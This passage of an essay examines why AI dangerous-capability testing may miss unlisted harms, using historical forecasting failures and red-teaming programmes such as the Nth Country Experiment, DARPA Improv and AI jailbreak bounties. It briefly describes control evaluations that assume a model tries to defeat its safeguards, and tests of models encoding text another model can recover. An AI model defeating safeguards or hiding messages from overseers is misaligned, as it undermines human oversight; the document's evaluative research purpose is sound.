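General ability scales also help less here, because the current set includes so few tasks that require a model to act over time. They could still support the claim that a very weak system is harmless. For a strong system, evaluators currently cannot show that failure on a list of tasks rules out other routes to harm.

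As models began to pass more of the tests, some researchers expected developers to need a different kind of argument. In early 2025, Transformer reported that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year. Developers would then have to argue that a model couldn't do dangerous things while people were watching it closely. Redwood was developing control evaluations to test this. In these evaluations, human testers assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards and propose strategies it could use, often with help from AI.

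A control evaluation doesn't depend on the model being incapable of harm, which is a clear advantage as models improve. But it has a similar problem, because the testers have to think of the strategies. A model that fails with every strategy they propose might still succeed with one they missed.

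## How people misjudged the uses of earlier technologies

People have made well-documented mistakes in predicting how new technologies would be used. Experts have called something impossible shortly before somebody found a way to do it. Others have overlooked a use, or thought of one and set it aside. People have also prepared for dangers that turned out smaller than they feared. These mistakes have different causes, and a longer list of threats would have prevented only some of them.

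### Atomic energy in 1933

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science about recent experiments in splitting atoms. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported him as saying that the experiments had proved hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be "moonshine". Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quotes him more fully. Rutherford said that nobody could control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value, and that he believed people were "not likely ever to be able to do so". *The Power of the Atom*, a newspaper item from about a decade earlier, shows that he already doubted anyone would control the atom's energy.

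Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in London. He recalled that the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. If a neutron could split an atom of some element, and the split released two neutrons, each of those could split another atom. If none escaped, the number of neutrons would double each round. Starting from one neutron, 80 rounds would produce about 1.2 × 10²⁴, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

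According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Rutherford had been talking about a different method, breaking nuclei with accelerated protons. He was right that this method uses far more energy than it releases, because an experimenter has to put energy into every proton and most of them miss. A chain reaction avoids this problem because each split supplies the neutrons for the next.

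The essay *Technology Forecasting* argues that pessimists often picture one way of building something, notice a step that looks too hard, and conclude that nobody will ever build it, even though only one of many possible routes has to work. Anyone who claims that every route to a harm passes through one bottleneck may be making the same mistake.

Szilard still didn't know which element to use, and his first candidate, beryllium, was wrong. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that nobody in England would back such a fantastic idea, though the Russians might. In spring 1934 Szilard applied for a patent describing the chain reaction, and he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He understood the danger because he had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1913 novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. Wells had imagined this use twenty years before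 a physicist worked out how to achieve it. The first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942.

Enrico Fermi, who oversaw that experiment, had also been doubtful. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online companion to the AI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!" When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility. Pressed further, he put the chance at 10%, which Rabi did not consider remote.

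The Rutherford story is less tidy than most people tell it. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that Szilard had the idea "the very next morning", but the blog post *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out a footnote in which Ord added that Rutherford's confidence had irritated Szilard into looking for a way to release nuclear energy, so the forecast helped cause its own failure. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, Szilard said in one account that he had the idea as soon as he read the newspaper, and in another that he thought about the problem for weeks. Rutherford may also not have been completely frank. The Science News article *Atomic Anatomy* describes his fear that people would release the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace, which would have given him a reason to play down the possibility.

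### Uses that nobody was looking for

If the early laser was ever a solution looking for a problem, as people often describe it, it was not one for long. In 1967, seven years after the first working laser, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener included lasers in a list of 100 innovations they expected by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that their entry covered cutting, welding, measurement, communication and weapons, among other uses. A panel of experts later rated it one of the four best forecasts on the list. But the entry was very broad, and a reader in 1967 would not have guessed from the word "sensing" that supermarkets would use lasers to read prices.

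Forecasters also predicted only part of how drones would be used. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. Three of its five sources expected swarms of armed drones that could destroy many targets on the ground. That forecast concerned loitering munitions, which are built as weapons, but soldiers in Ukraine have also dropped explosives from drones sold to hobbyists. A planner who trusted the forecast would have been ready for armed drones, but might have expected only well-funded armies to have them. The forecast included the type of attack but not how cheap it would become or how many people could then carry it out.

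Researchers at a drug company in North Carolina had been using AI to look for new medicines without considering how anyone might misuse it. Hendrix (2022) explains in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* that they began to consider misuse because a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited them to a security conference. They started with a thought experiment, then showed on a computer that someone could use the technology to find toxic molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presents their paper as a "wake-up call" for the field.

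Nobody made any of the molecules, so the 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* treats the episode as evidence that such a system is easy to redirect, not that these particular molecules would have been poisonous. The researchers already knew enough to see the problem, but they had no reason to think about it until they were invited to a conference.

### Hijacked aircraft before 2001

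On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, examined whether anyone had foreseen this. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report, lists four failures that the attacks revealed, in imagination, policy, capabilities and management, but it also describes a suicide hijacking as "imaginable, and imagined".

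The idea of using a plane as a weapon had come up repeatedly before the attacks of September 11th 2001. In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. In August 1998 American intelligence agencies heard, but could not confirm, that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. That year Richard Clarke, a White House official responsible for counterterrorism, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would have to ask the president for rules on when to fire. There was no procedure for doing that, and the exercise ended without a clear answer.

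In 1996, after an airliner crashed off New York, President Clinton appointed a commission under Vice President Al Gore to study aviation security. Its members consulted many experts inside and outside government, but their report did not mention suicide hijackings or the use of aircraft as weapons. It focused on bombs in planes, the method of the Philippine plot, although it also criticised the lax screening of passengers and what they carried. It is hard to tell from the report whether the members never thought of suicide hijackings or discussed them and left them out.

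In August 1999, intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration wrote a paper on the threat of an al-Qaeda hijacking. One of their scenarios was a suicide operation, which they judged unlikely because it would not offer "an opportunity for dialogue". They assumed that the hijackers' main goal would be to free prisoners, which would require negotiation. They therefore considered a suicide hijacking "an option of last resort".

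The FAA's analysts had listed the right use and reasoned soundly about it, but they were wrong about what the attackers wanted. Their assumption was already doubtful. A national intelligence estimate in 1995 had concluded that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 wanted to kill a lot of people rather than achieve a more traditional political goal, and Al-Qaeda and other groups had used suicide attackers in trucks.

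Planners at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the military command that guards the continent's airspace, also proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would crash into the Pentagon. They dropped the idea at an early stage because it seemed too unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. The scenario would still have been easier to handle than the 2001 attacks, because NORAD's planners assumed that a hijacked aircraft would come from abroad, giving them time to identify and intercept it. All four planes hijacked in 2001 took off from American airports.

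### Nuclear powers that never appeared

Some warnings have been much too gloomy. In an October 1960 presidential debate, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), John F. Kennedy said there were signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would be able to make nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. By then, five nations had tested one.

In a more famous warning, given as president, Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* counts two new ones by 1975, Israel and India, both unofficial. With China, which tested its first weapon in 1964, that makes seven, less than half of Kennedy's lower figure for 1975, and there are nine today.

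But Kennedy said this could happen "unless we are successful", and he was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. CNAS, an American think tank, judged in June 2026 that the United States and other countries had been relatively successful at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The count may therefore be low partly because of warnings like Kennedy's, though there is no way to test this.

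*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed six decades of nuclear proliferation forecasts and found that they were usually far too pessimistic, with independent experts more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. Early forecasters paid too much attention to which countries had the technology and too little to which ones wanted the weapons. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) argues that American experts shared a view of nuclear history that limited the policies they could imagine, so a failure of imagination can lead people to overestimate a danger as well as to miss one.

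Yusuf also found that forecasters had suspected every country that later built nuclear weapons. But they were poor at predicting how many of the suspects would build them, or when. In August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, American intelligence analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. But they overestimated Soviet progress on missiles, predicting in 1957 that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it had four.

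These overestimates were expensive. According to Yusuf, exaggerated forecasts of Soviet strength gave American officials a reason to build a much larger arsenal than they needed for deterrence. But the forecasts also did some good by strengthening the case for arms control.

### Failing to imagine and failing to act

Asking how experts would have responded to a one-page description of a use can help show whether they failed to imagine it or failed to act on it. The drug researchers took the problem seriously as soon as somebody raised it. The FAA's analysts had already written such a description themselves, so giving them more ideas would not have helped.

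If nobody has thought of a use, the remedy is to have more people look for it, especially people who think differently. Clarke told the Commission that his concern about aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence agencies' warnings, and Szilard's concern about chain reactions owed a good deal to H. G. Wells.

People who dismiss a possible use need to record why, and what evidence would change their minds. The FAA's reason was that hijackers want to negotiate. Anyone who saw that reason stated on its own could have compared it with the 1995 estimate and listed signs that would count against it, such as extremists learning to fly large jets. In August 2001 the heads of the CIA received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", about a man arrested after behaving suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The briefing did not change their warnings, because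 nobody had decided beforehand that such news would matter. The Commission concluded that the government's established methods for anticipating surprise attacks had not failed but "were not really tried".

"Unlikely" is also not enough of a reason to dismiss a danger. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth its cost if

p × L × r > C,

where p is the chance of the attack, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the precaution would prevent, and C is the cost. Take an attack that would cause £10 billion of damage, and stronger cockpit doors that would cost £2 million and halve the expected loss. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, the doors save £5 million on average and are worth buying. If it is one in 10,000, they save £500,000 and are not. Two experts could agree that the attack was unlikely and still disagree about whether to buy the doors, which is why Rabi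 was right to ask Fermi for a number.

But nobody can take a separate precaution against every danger that someone has imagined. Clarke testified that a warning of a suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens or even hundreds of thousands of warnings about terrorism. At £2 million each, precautions against 100,000 of them would cost £200 billion. It makes sense to start with measures that work against many threats. The Commission suggested several, including stronger cockpit doors and searches of passengers whom the screening system had flagged. Either could have stopped an ordinary hijacking too, so officials could have justified them without believing in the suicide scenario.

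Even a good case for action may not persuade anyone. The Commission acknowledged that it would have been hard to win support for a costly change in air defences to guard against something that had never happened. It also observed that a major effort is hardest to start while the problem still looks small. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks, even if the new administration had adopted it immediately.

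When experts say something is impossible, it helps to ask which route they have in mind and whether they have considered others. To avoid overestimating a danger, it helps to ask who would want to cause the harm, as well as who could.

### How often forecasts come true

Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, tried to measure the accuracy of technology forecasts more systematically. They took 81 statements about military technology from five publications, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged how far each statement had come true, and the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

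Kott and Perconti also describe three earlier studies. Fye and colleagues checked whether technologies arrived close to the predicted year. Parente and Anderson-Parente revisited 18 scenarios from 1981 about mental health care. Albright had a panel rate Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, and the 45% in the table is the share Muehlhauser reports.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
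|---|---|---|---|
| Military technology, 1990s | 20 to 30 | A working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Mental health care, 1981 | 30 | The scenario occurred, or failed to occur, as predicted | 72% |
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations, 1967 | 33 | The panel rated it as having happened | About 45% |
| Various technologies | 1 to 10 | It arrived close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
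| Various technologies | 11 or more | It arrived close to the predicted year | 14% |

Reported accuracy varies widely, partly because the researchers used different standards. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of up to 30% of the forecast's length, so a technology predicted for 20 years ahead had to arrive within six years of the predicted date. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed by 2020. They also left out statements that were too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats, so they treated "possible, if research succeeds" as an unconditional prediction.

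Forecasters did best with information technology. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy scores of 0.87 for technologies that handle information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because their cost and performance were already following steady trends in 1967.

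Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, but about half that share came true. Their wording is somewhat ambiguous, but Muehlhauser, who has studied forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks this is the most likely reading.

These results are less useful for judging whether people can foresee uses. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed, because a new weapon may have to wait for a war before anyone uses it. A forecaster who correctly predicted a drone would therefore get full credit even without knowing how soldiers would use it.

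The larger gap is that none of these percentages includes the technologies that nobody forecast. A hit rate is

correct forecasts / all forecasts,

but someone worried about surprises needs to know

developments that people forecast / all developments that occurred.

If forecasters make 100 predictions and 76 come true, their hit rate is 76%. Those 76 would be 80% of the important developments in that period if 95 occurred, but only 10% if 760 occurred. Kott and Perconti call the lack of any count of missed technologies a profound limitation, and note that a country could face a catastrophic surprise from a technology that forecasters missed. By contrast, the lists made by forecasters in Yusuf's survey included every future nuclear power, but also many countries that never became one.

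Good studies of forecasting are also rare. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, considered 327 articles in its final stage. Only 25 described their methods and data clearly and tested the forecasts against data the forecaster had not used. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from past forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Forecasters had seldom given probabilities, many of their statements were too vague to check, and there was usually no simpler method to compare them with. Without such a comparison, a forecaster can score well by predicting only the obvious, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion.

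### Famous misses and forgotten warnings

Without good statistics, people argue from examples. Muehlhauser observes that writers who think long-range forecasting works list forecasts that look prescient, while sceptics list embarrassing failures. Sceptics often cite Rutherford's speech. Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both used it to argue that experts may fail to see a major advance coming, including in AI.

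The post *Failures in technology forecasting?* objects that four famous cases are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of all predictions about technology. One reader replied in the comments that even hand-picked cases can set a minimum for the share of major advances that surprise almost everyone. If history contains only about 100 advances as important as nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, and those two surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of such advances did.

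That is a fair point, but it doesn't tell us how far to trust an expert who calls something impossible. For that, we would need to know how often such claims have been right. Kahn and Wiener expected humans to be hibernating for months or years by 2000. Anyone who dismissed that prediction in 1967 was right, but correct dismissals like that are rarely remembered. If experts made 1,000 such denials and 20 were wrong, they would have been right 98% of the time, but a book of famous mistakes would include only the 20.

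Hindsight also distorts how we judge individual cases. The Commission quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but obscure and full of conflicting meanings before it. An investigator working backwards from the attacks of 2001 will soon find the report about Libyans and the World Trade Center, but an official in 1998 had to pick it out from thousands of others. Even a filter that discarded 99% of 100,000 warnings without losing a real one would have left 1,000 to investigate.

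Successful precautions leave little trace. If the FAA had ordered stronger cockpit doors in 1999 and the September 11 hijackers had given up, people might now remember the doors as a waste of money. People can also forget correct warnings. In a 1995 estimate, US intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named Wall Street, the White House, the Capitol and civil aviation as vulnerable, but most people remember the period for what officials failed to foresee.

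A fairer test would start from a list of important developments, chosen without regard to whether anyone had predicted them, and then search the records for predictions of them. The reader who made the 2% argument also suggested using a set of abrupt technological advances collected by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts chose them because they broke with earlier trends, not because they had been badly predicted, though such advances are probably more surprising than most.

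## Asking people to find uses nobody has listed

An organisation that does not want to wait for a surprise can ask people to look for one. It usually does this by red teaming, which means testing a system or plan by taking the part of an adversary. Tucker (2004), in *Biological Threat Assessment*, traces the name to the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union and its allies. Red-teaming exercises differ in how much the organisers decide beforehand:

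- In a fixed-route test, the organisers set both the task and the way to do it. The baking committee might ask volunteers to send the chatbot photographs of sunken loaves and follow its advice.
- In a fixed-goal search, they name the goal and let participants choose the route. The committee might offer £50 to any beginner who can win the bread class with the chatbot's help.
- In an open-goal search, they fix only the resources. The committee might hand over the chatbot, the rulebook and twenty years of results, and ask what anyone could do with them that the show would regret.

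Volunteers with photographs of loaves would never have found the rye biscuits. Beginners trying to win the bread class would also have missed them, but might have found them if the goal had been to win any prize. People in an open-goal search could have found the biscuits, and might also have noticed that the chatbot can write four hundred convincing complaints about a judge.

The more the organisers leave open, the harder the results are to mark. A fixed-route test needs only an answer key. A fixed-goal search needs a judge who can recognise success, and an open-goal search also needs someone to decide whether the result matters.

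### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment, a search with a fixed goal. American officials worried about how many more countries might get the bomb, and the laboratory wanted to know whether a few physicists could design one without access to secrets.

*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the rules the physicists worked under. Their goal was a credible nuclear weapon design with a "militarily significant" yield. The organisers did not define this term beyond suggesting that a few such weapons should give a small nation a significant effect on its foreign relations. The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory for calculations and experiments, as long as these also relied on open information.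 The organisers ignored the problems of making the nuclear material and building the weapon in order to concentrate on the design.

The three physicists who took part had all received doctorates in 1964, in subjects not closely related to weapons, such as liquid helium. They and the supervising committee communicated only in writing, so that facial expressions could not give anything away. Laboratory staff answered exactly what the physicists asked and volunteered nothing. Frank, who spoke for the committee, compared the staff to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but does not tell the tourist he is driving the wrong way.

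The laboratory had planned on one year, but the physicists took almost three. They spent about three person-years on the design, nearly half of that on the final report and other documents. Making the material would have cost far more than designing the weapon. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, reports an estimate of $60 million for a suitable plant, plus about $10 million a year to run it. The experiment therefore did not reduce the main bottleneck to a nuclear weapon, which was producing the material.

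The quality of the design is harder to judge. Dobson, one of the physicists, recalled Frank telling them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The committee also gave them a party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, objected that the public record contained no evidence of success. Censors had removed most of the laboratory's assessment, and in what remained, two reviewers warned that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The 1969 report, declassified since then, weakens this objection a little, because Frank told officials at the briefings that the experiment had succeeded. But censors cut most of that report too, so outsiders still cannot check whether it did.

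Even if the design would have worked, it came from unusually able participants. The laboratory was strict in choosing its postdoctoral researchers, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design.

The physicists also chose the harder of two types of bomb. They thought it had more potential, but they also found it more appealing to work on. They admitted they could have finished the other type much sooner. The reviewers remarked that the government of a real Nth country might care less about an appealing problem and more about quick results. Tucker calls this mistake mirror-imaging, the belief that an adversary would approach a problem as the analyst would. AI researchers on a red team could similarly spend weeks on an elegant attack that no fraudster would bother with.

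### A germ factory from ordinary suppliers

In the late 1990s the Pentagon ran another fixed-goal search to see whether someone could build a germ factory from commercially available parts. Its experts assembled a small one at the Nevada Test Site and ran it twice, in 1999 and 2000, using only harmless substitutes for dangerous germs. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) puts the cost at $1.6 million, while *Nevada Test Site*, a page on the defence site GlobalSecurity, puts it at roughly $1 million.

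*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), a *New York Times* report, made the project public in September 2001. Pentagon officials told the reporters that it had demonstrated how easily a terrorist or rogue nation could build such a plant. That claim goes further than the test did, because the builders were government experts. The project's spokeswoman told AlterNet that someone like her, with no technical background, would find it difficult. The test showed that getting the money and parts need not stop a skilled team, but it could not show how many terrorists have such a team or whether they could obtain a dangerous germ to put in the plant.

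The Pentagon also wanted to know whether such a plant gives off signs that sensors could detect from outside. It kept the answer secret.

### Asking hobbyists for threats

In 2016 DARPA, the American military's advanced research agency, tried an open-goal search called Improv. *Mining Everyday Technologies to Anticipate Possibilities* (2016) invited engineers, biologists, information technologists and others to turn things anyone could buy into security threats. Skilled hobbyists were as welcome as credentialed professionals. John Main, who ran the programme, explained that DARPA used to assemble a small group of experts for this kind of work, but so much powerful technology was now on sale that any such group "only covers a small slice of the available possibilities".

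According to IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Invites Techies to Turn Off-the-Shelf Products Into Weapons*, the programme had four stages:

1. Applicants proposed an idea through a website.
2. DARPA paid $40,000 for a feasibility study of each idea it found most alarming.
3. The inventors of the most promising ideas received another $70,000 to build a prototype, ideally within about 90 days of having the concept.
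4. Military laboratories helped to evaluate a few of the prototypes.

An idea that reached the prototype stage therefore cost $110,000, less than a tenth of AlterNet's figure for the germ factory. However, DARPA did restrict the goal. At the launch it asked for threats to security in general, but by October 2016 it was asking for threats to military operations, equipment or personnel, so a cheap new way to rob pensioners would not have qualified.

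The public has learned very little about what Improv found. DARPA's *Improv* page lists two goals, to develop examples of what people could do with easily obtained technology and then to develop countermeasures. It marks the programme as complete and gives no results. Main had warned that DARPA might never publish them. DARPA later ran a second programme, which its *Improv 2* page describes as a study of small systems made from commercial parts and open-source software. That suggests somebody thought the first one worthwhile, but agencies continue programmes for many reasons. There is no public answer to the question an AI evaluator would most like answered, which is whether the hobbyists found anything that a small group of experts would have missed.

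### Turning an idea into a warning

Finding a dangerous use does not protect anyone if officials then do nothing useful about it, as happened before the attacks of September 2001. The 9/11 Commission wanted a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and it thought American intelligence agencies already had one, developed after Pearl Harbor mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. The agencies still applied it to al-Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not to aircraft used as weapons.

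An AI evaluator could also apply the method's four steps to a suspected use, such as a fraudster asking a model to work out who is behind an anonymous account.

1. **Think through how the attack would work.** The Commission believed that analysts who took al-Qaeda's point of view would soon have noticed its main constraint, finding someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet. The fraudster's constraint might be finding enough of the victim's writing under both names.
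2. **List the signs that somebody is preparing it.** For the hijackings, one sign would have been suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. For the fraud, it could be an account that pastes in posts by dozens of strangers and asks who wrote each one. The evaluator should also list signs in the models themselves, such as a new version that identifies authors more often than the last.
3. **Make somebody responsible for looking.** Nobody had asked the intelligence agencies to watch for flight training, so an FBI report from July 2001 about possible terrorists training in Arizona set off no alarm. The evaluator could run a test of author identification on every new model and ask the developer to count suspicious requests.
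4. **Prepare a defence, or at least an earlier warning.** No agency had examined all the defences against a hijacked aircraft together. The developer could train the model not to name private individuals, or decide in advance what level of suspicious requests would make it act.

An evaluator can start this work as soon as somebody suggests a use, without first deciding whether it is likely. The method's weakness is that analysts can list signs only of attacks they have thought of, so they still need people to supply the ideas.

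### How AI developers use outside experts

OpenAI has brought in outsiders to red-team its models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes the process. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test, such as cybersecurity or medicine, and write some questions about who could harm whom. They then look for testers who know those areas, and consider differences in profession, education, age, gender, location and language. When staff want to discover new risks, they often give testers open-ended instructions and let them explore as they choose.

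The outsiders can add their own areas, but a list may still steer them, just as a sample coffee cup steered students who had to design one.

Organisers must also decide which version of the model to provide. An early version without safeguards suits open-ended exploration because it won't keep refusing requests, but it is harder to use and may be less capable than the finished model. The released product is what real users will have, but findings from it come too late to affect the release. The interface also matters, and Ahmad and colleagues expect people to explore more in an ordinary chat window than in a data-labelling form, which directs them to specific tasks.

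OpenAI has turned some findings into new tests. People trying out GPT-4 discovered that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it. People trying out GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built a check for whether the model departed from the approved voice.

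For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the red team's, then used GPT-4 again to check whether the system refused each bad request or rewrote it acceptably. OpenAI can easily repeat a test like this on later models. Once a test covers a use, the next group of people should look for other uses.

*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that at least 12 experts assessed biological risk and gave a median rating for uplift of 2 out of 4. They found the model a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights. A median describes typical help well but is a poor way to look for unlisted uses. If 11 experts found nothing unusual and one found a new route, the median would barely move, and an evaluator would learn more from that one expert's notes.

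### Bounties and contests

A bounty pays for results instead of time. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI offers $25,000 bounty for universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.5 bio safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get past the model's safeguards on five biological questions with a single prompt. OpenAI vetted applicants and gave them three months. PureSource News reports that people in a similar programme for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worked for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also had people inside and outside the company attack Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

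These searches are useful, but their fixed goal is to find ways to get forbidden answers. An unlisted use is one that nobody has thought to forbid. For example, the chatbot at the baking show would have read the old results for anyone who asked, but nobody could have claimed a bounty for discovering this.

OpenAI came closer to an open-goal search in late 2023. Its *Preparedness Challenge* (2023) asked people to imagine that they were malicious and had unrestricted access to its speech, image and text models, and to describe the "most unique, while still being probable" catastrophic misuse. Up to ten entrants would each receive $25,000 in credits for OpenAI's services. OpenAI wrote in *Frontier risk and preparedness* that it wanted to identify less obvious areas of concern, and it was also recruiting. Entrants sent a few short answers and a document of up to three pages, so OpenAI was collecting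 ideas rather than demonstrations. The question included a detailed example, which may have made some ideas easier to think of than others.

In August 2025 OpenAI ran a larger contest for gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone could download. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the aim was for researchers, developers and hobbyists to help identify novel safety issues. The prize fund was $500,000, according to Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 submissions. A member of MCML, a German research centre, led a highly ranked team that studied ways around safeguards based on the model's reasoning. Holistic AI (2025), one of ten winners, received $50,000 for comparing attacks on a model alone with attacks on a model working as an agent. Both entries concern flaws in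 AI systems rather than new uses for them. Two entries out of more than 600 are weak evidence, but entrants can be expected to submit the kind of finding that the prizes reward.

### What the money buys

| Search | What participants could choose | Participants | Cost or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | Route | Three physicists | About three person-years |
| Germ factory | Route | Pentagon experts | $1 million to $1.6 million |
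| Improv | Goal and route | Professionals and hobbyists | $40,000 per study, then $70,000 per prototype |
| Preparedness Challenge | Goal and route | Public entrants | Up to $250,000 in credits |
| gpt-oss-20b contest | Flaw and route | Over 5,900 people | $500,000 in prizes |
| GPT-5.5 bounty | Prompt | Vetted applicants | $25,000 for full success |

A contest is a cheap way to reach a great variety of people, because the organiser doesn't pay most of them. With 600 submissions and $500,000 in prizes, the average submission earned about $830. Someone who normally charges $100 an hour would have to finish in about eight hours to break even on average. Students and enthusiasts may enter anyway, for the experience or the reputation. But a contest on these terms is unlikely to attract many people with expensive skills and no interest in AI, such as retired fraud investigators, who might be the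 people the organiser needs.

People with a salary or a fee can spend months on something that may fail. The Nth Country Experiment took about 6,000 hours, assuming 2,000 working hours a year, which is too much work to do for an average of $830. Contestants also have a reason to hide half-finished ideas from one another, while a paid team can combine them.

Good tools can partly make up for a lack of time. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a contest in which judges assessed the flaws that entrants found. Entrants could use Inspect, a testing framework from UK AISI, and the winner found that its automatic testing helped greatly.

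Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that using paid expert teams takes a lot of time and money, and that reading harmful material all day can hurt the people who do it. Early access may also give outside experts an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, people need to know more to judge how dangerous an answer is, so fewer people can help.

Improv's staged design looks like the best compromise for AI evaluators, although nobody outside DARPA knows how well it worked. DARPA first put out a call to a wide range of people, then paid a few of them enough to do the work properly. An AI evaluator who copied this design should also let people use the real model from the start. Reading twenty years of results sounds dull as a written proposal, and the beginner might have thought of it only after pasting in a table by accident.

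### Choosing among too many ideas

A successful open search soon creates Richard Clarke's problem of picking out the one warning that matters from a huge number of others. If DARPA had received 600 proposals and funded a study of each, the studies alone would have cost $24 million. Thirty studies and ten prototypes would have cost $1.9 million, but the other 570 proposals would only have been read.

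The readers would probably reject the strangest ideas first, which are the ones an open search is meant to find. If six of the 600 ideas are serious and readers have a 50% chance of recognising each one, they would discard three serious ideas on average, and nobody would know which ones.

AI evaluators can often try the first step of an idea in an afternoon. A quick test is worth running if its expected benefit is greater than its cost. If finding out early that an idea works is worth $1 million and the test costs $500, the test is worth running for any idea with more than a one in 2,000 chance of working. Evaluators therefore need to agree that an idea would matter if it worked, but they don't need to agree on whether it is likely to work before they try it.

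Evaluators can also ask for evidence along with the idea. OpenAI has its red teams record the prompts, the model's responses, a category, a level of risk and sometimes the reasons for that level. An evaluator with a transcript can run the same prompts again, whereas Clarke's colleagues had to assess rumours about people they could not question.

Grouping ideas by what they have in common shortens a long list. A hundred frauds may all depend on the model identifying anonymous authors, so one test and one safeguard could deal with most of them. A second group of readers, with different backgrounds, could review a random sample of the rejected ideas. If they would keep several, the first group was too strict or too alike.

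### Publishing a use without teaching it

An evaluator who has found a dangerous use needs to tell some people about it, and each of them could misuse it or pass it on. Livermore responded to this risk by letting its staff reveal that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded. Almost everything else was secret. Even the physicists needed security clearances, because the law treated any weapon design as secret from the moment they thought of it.

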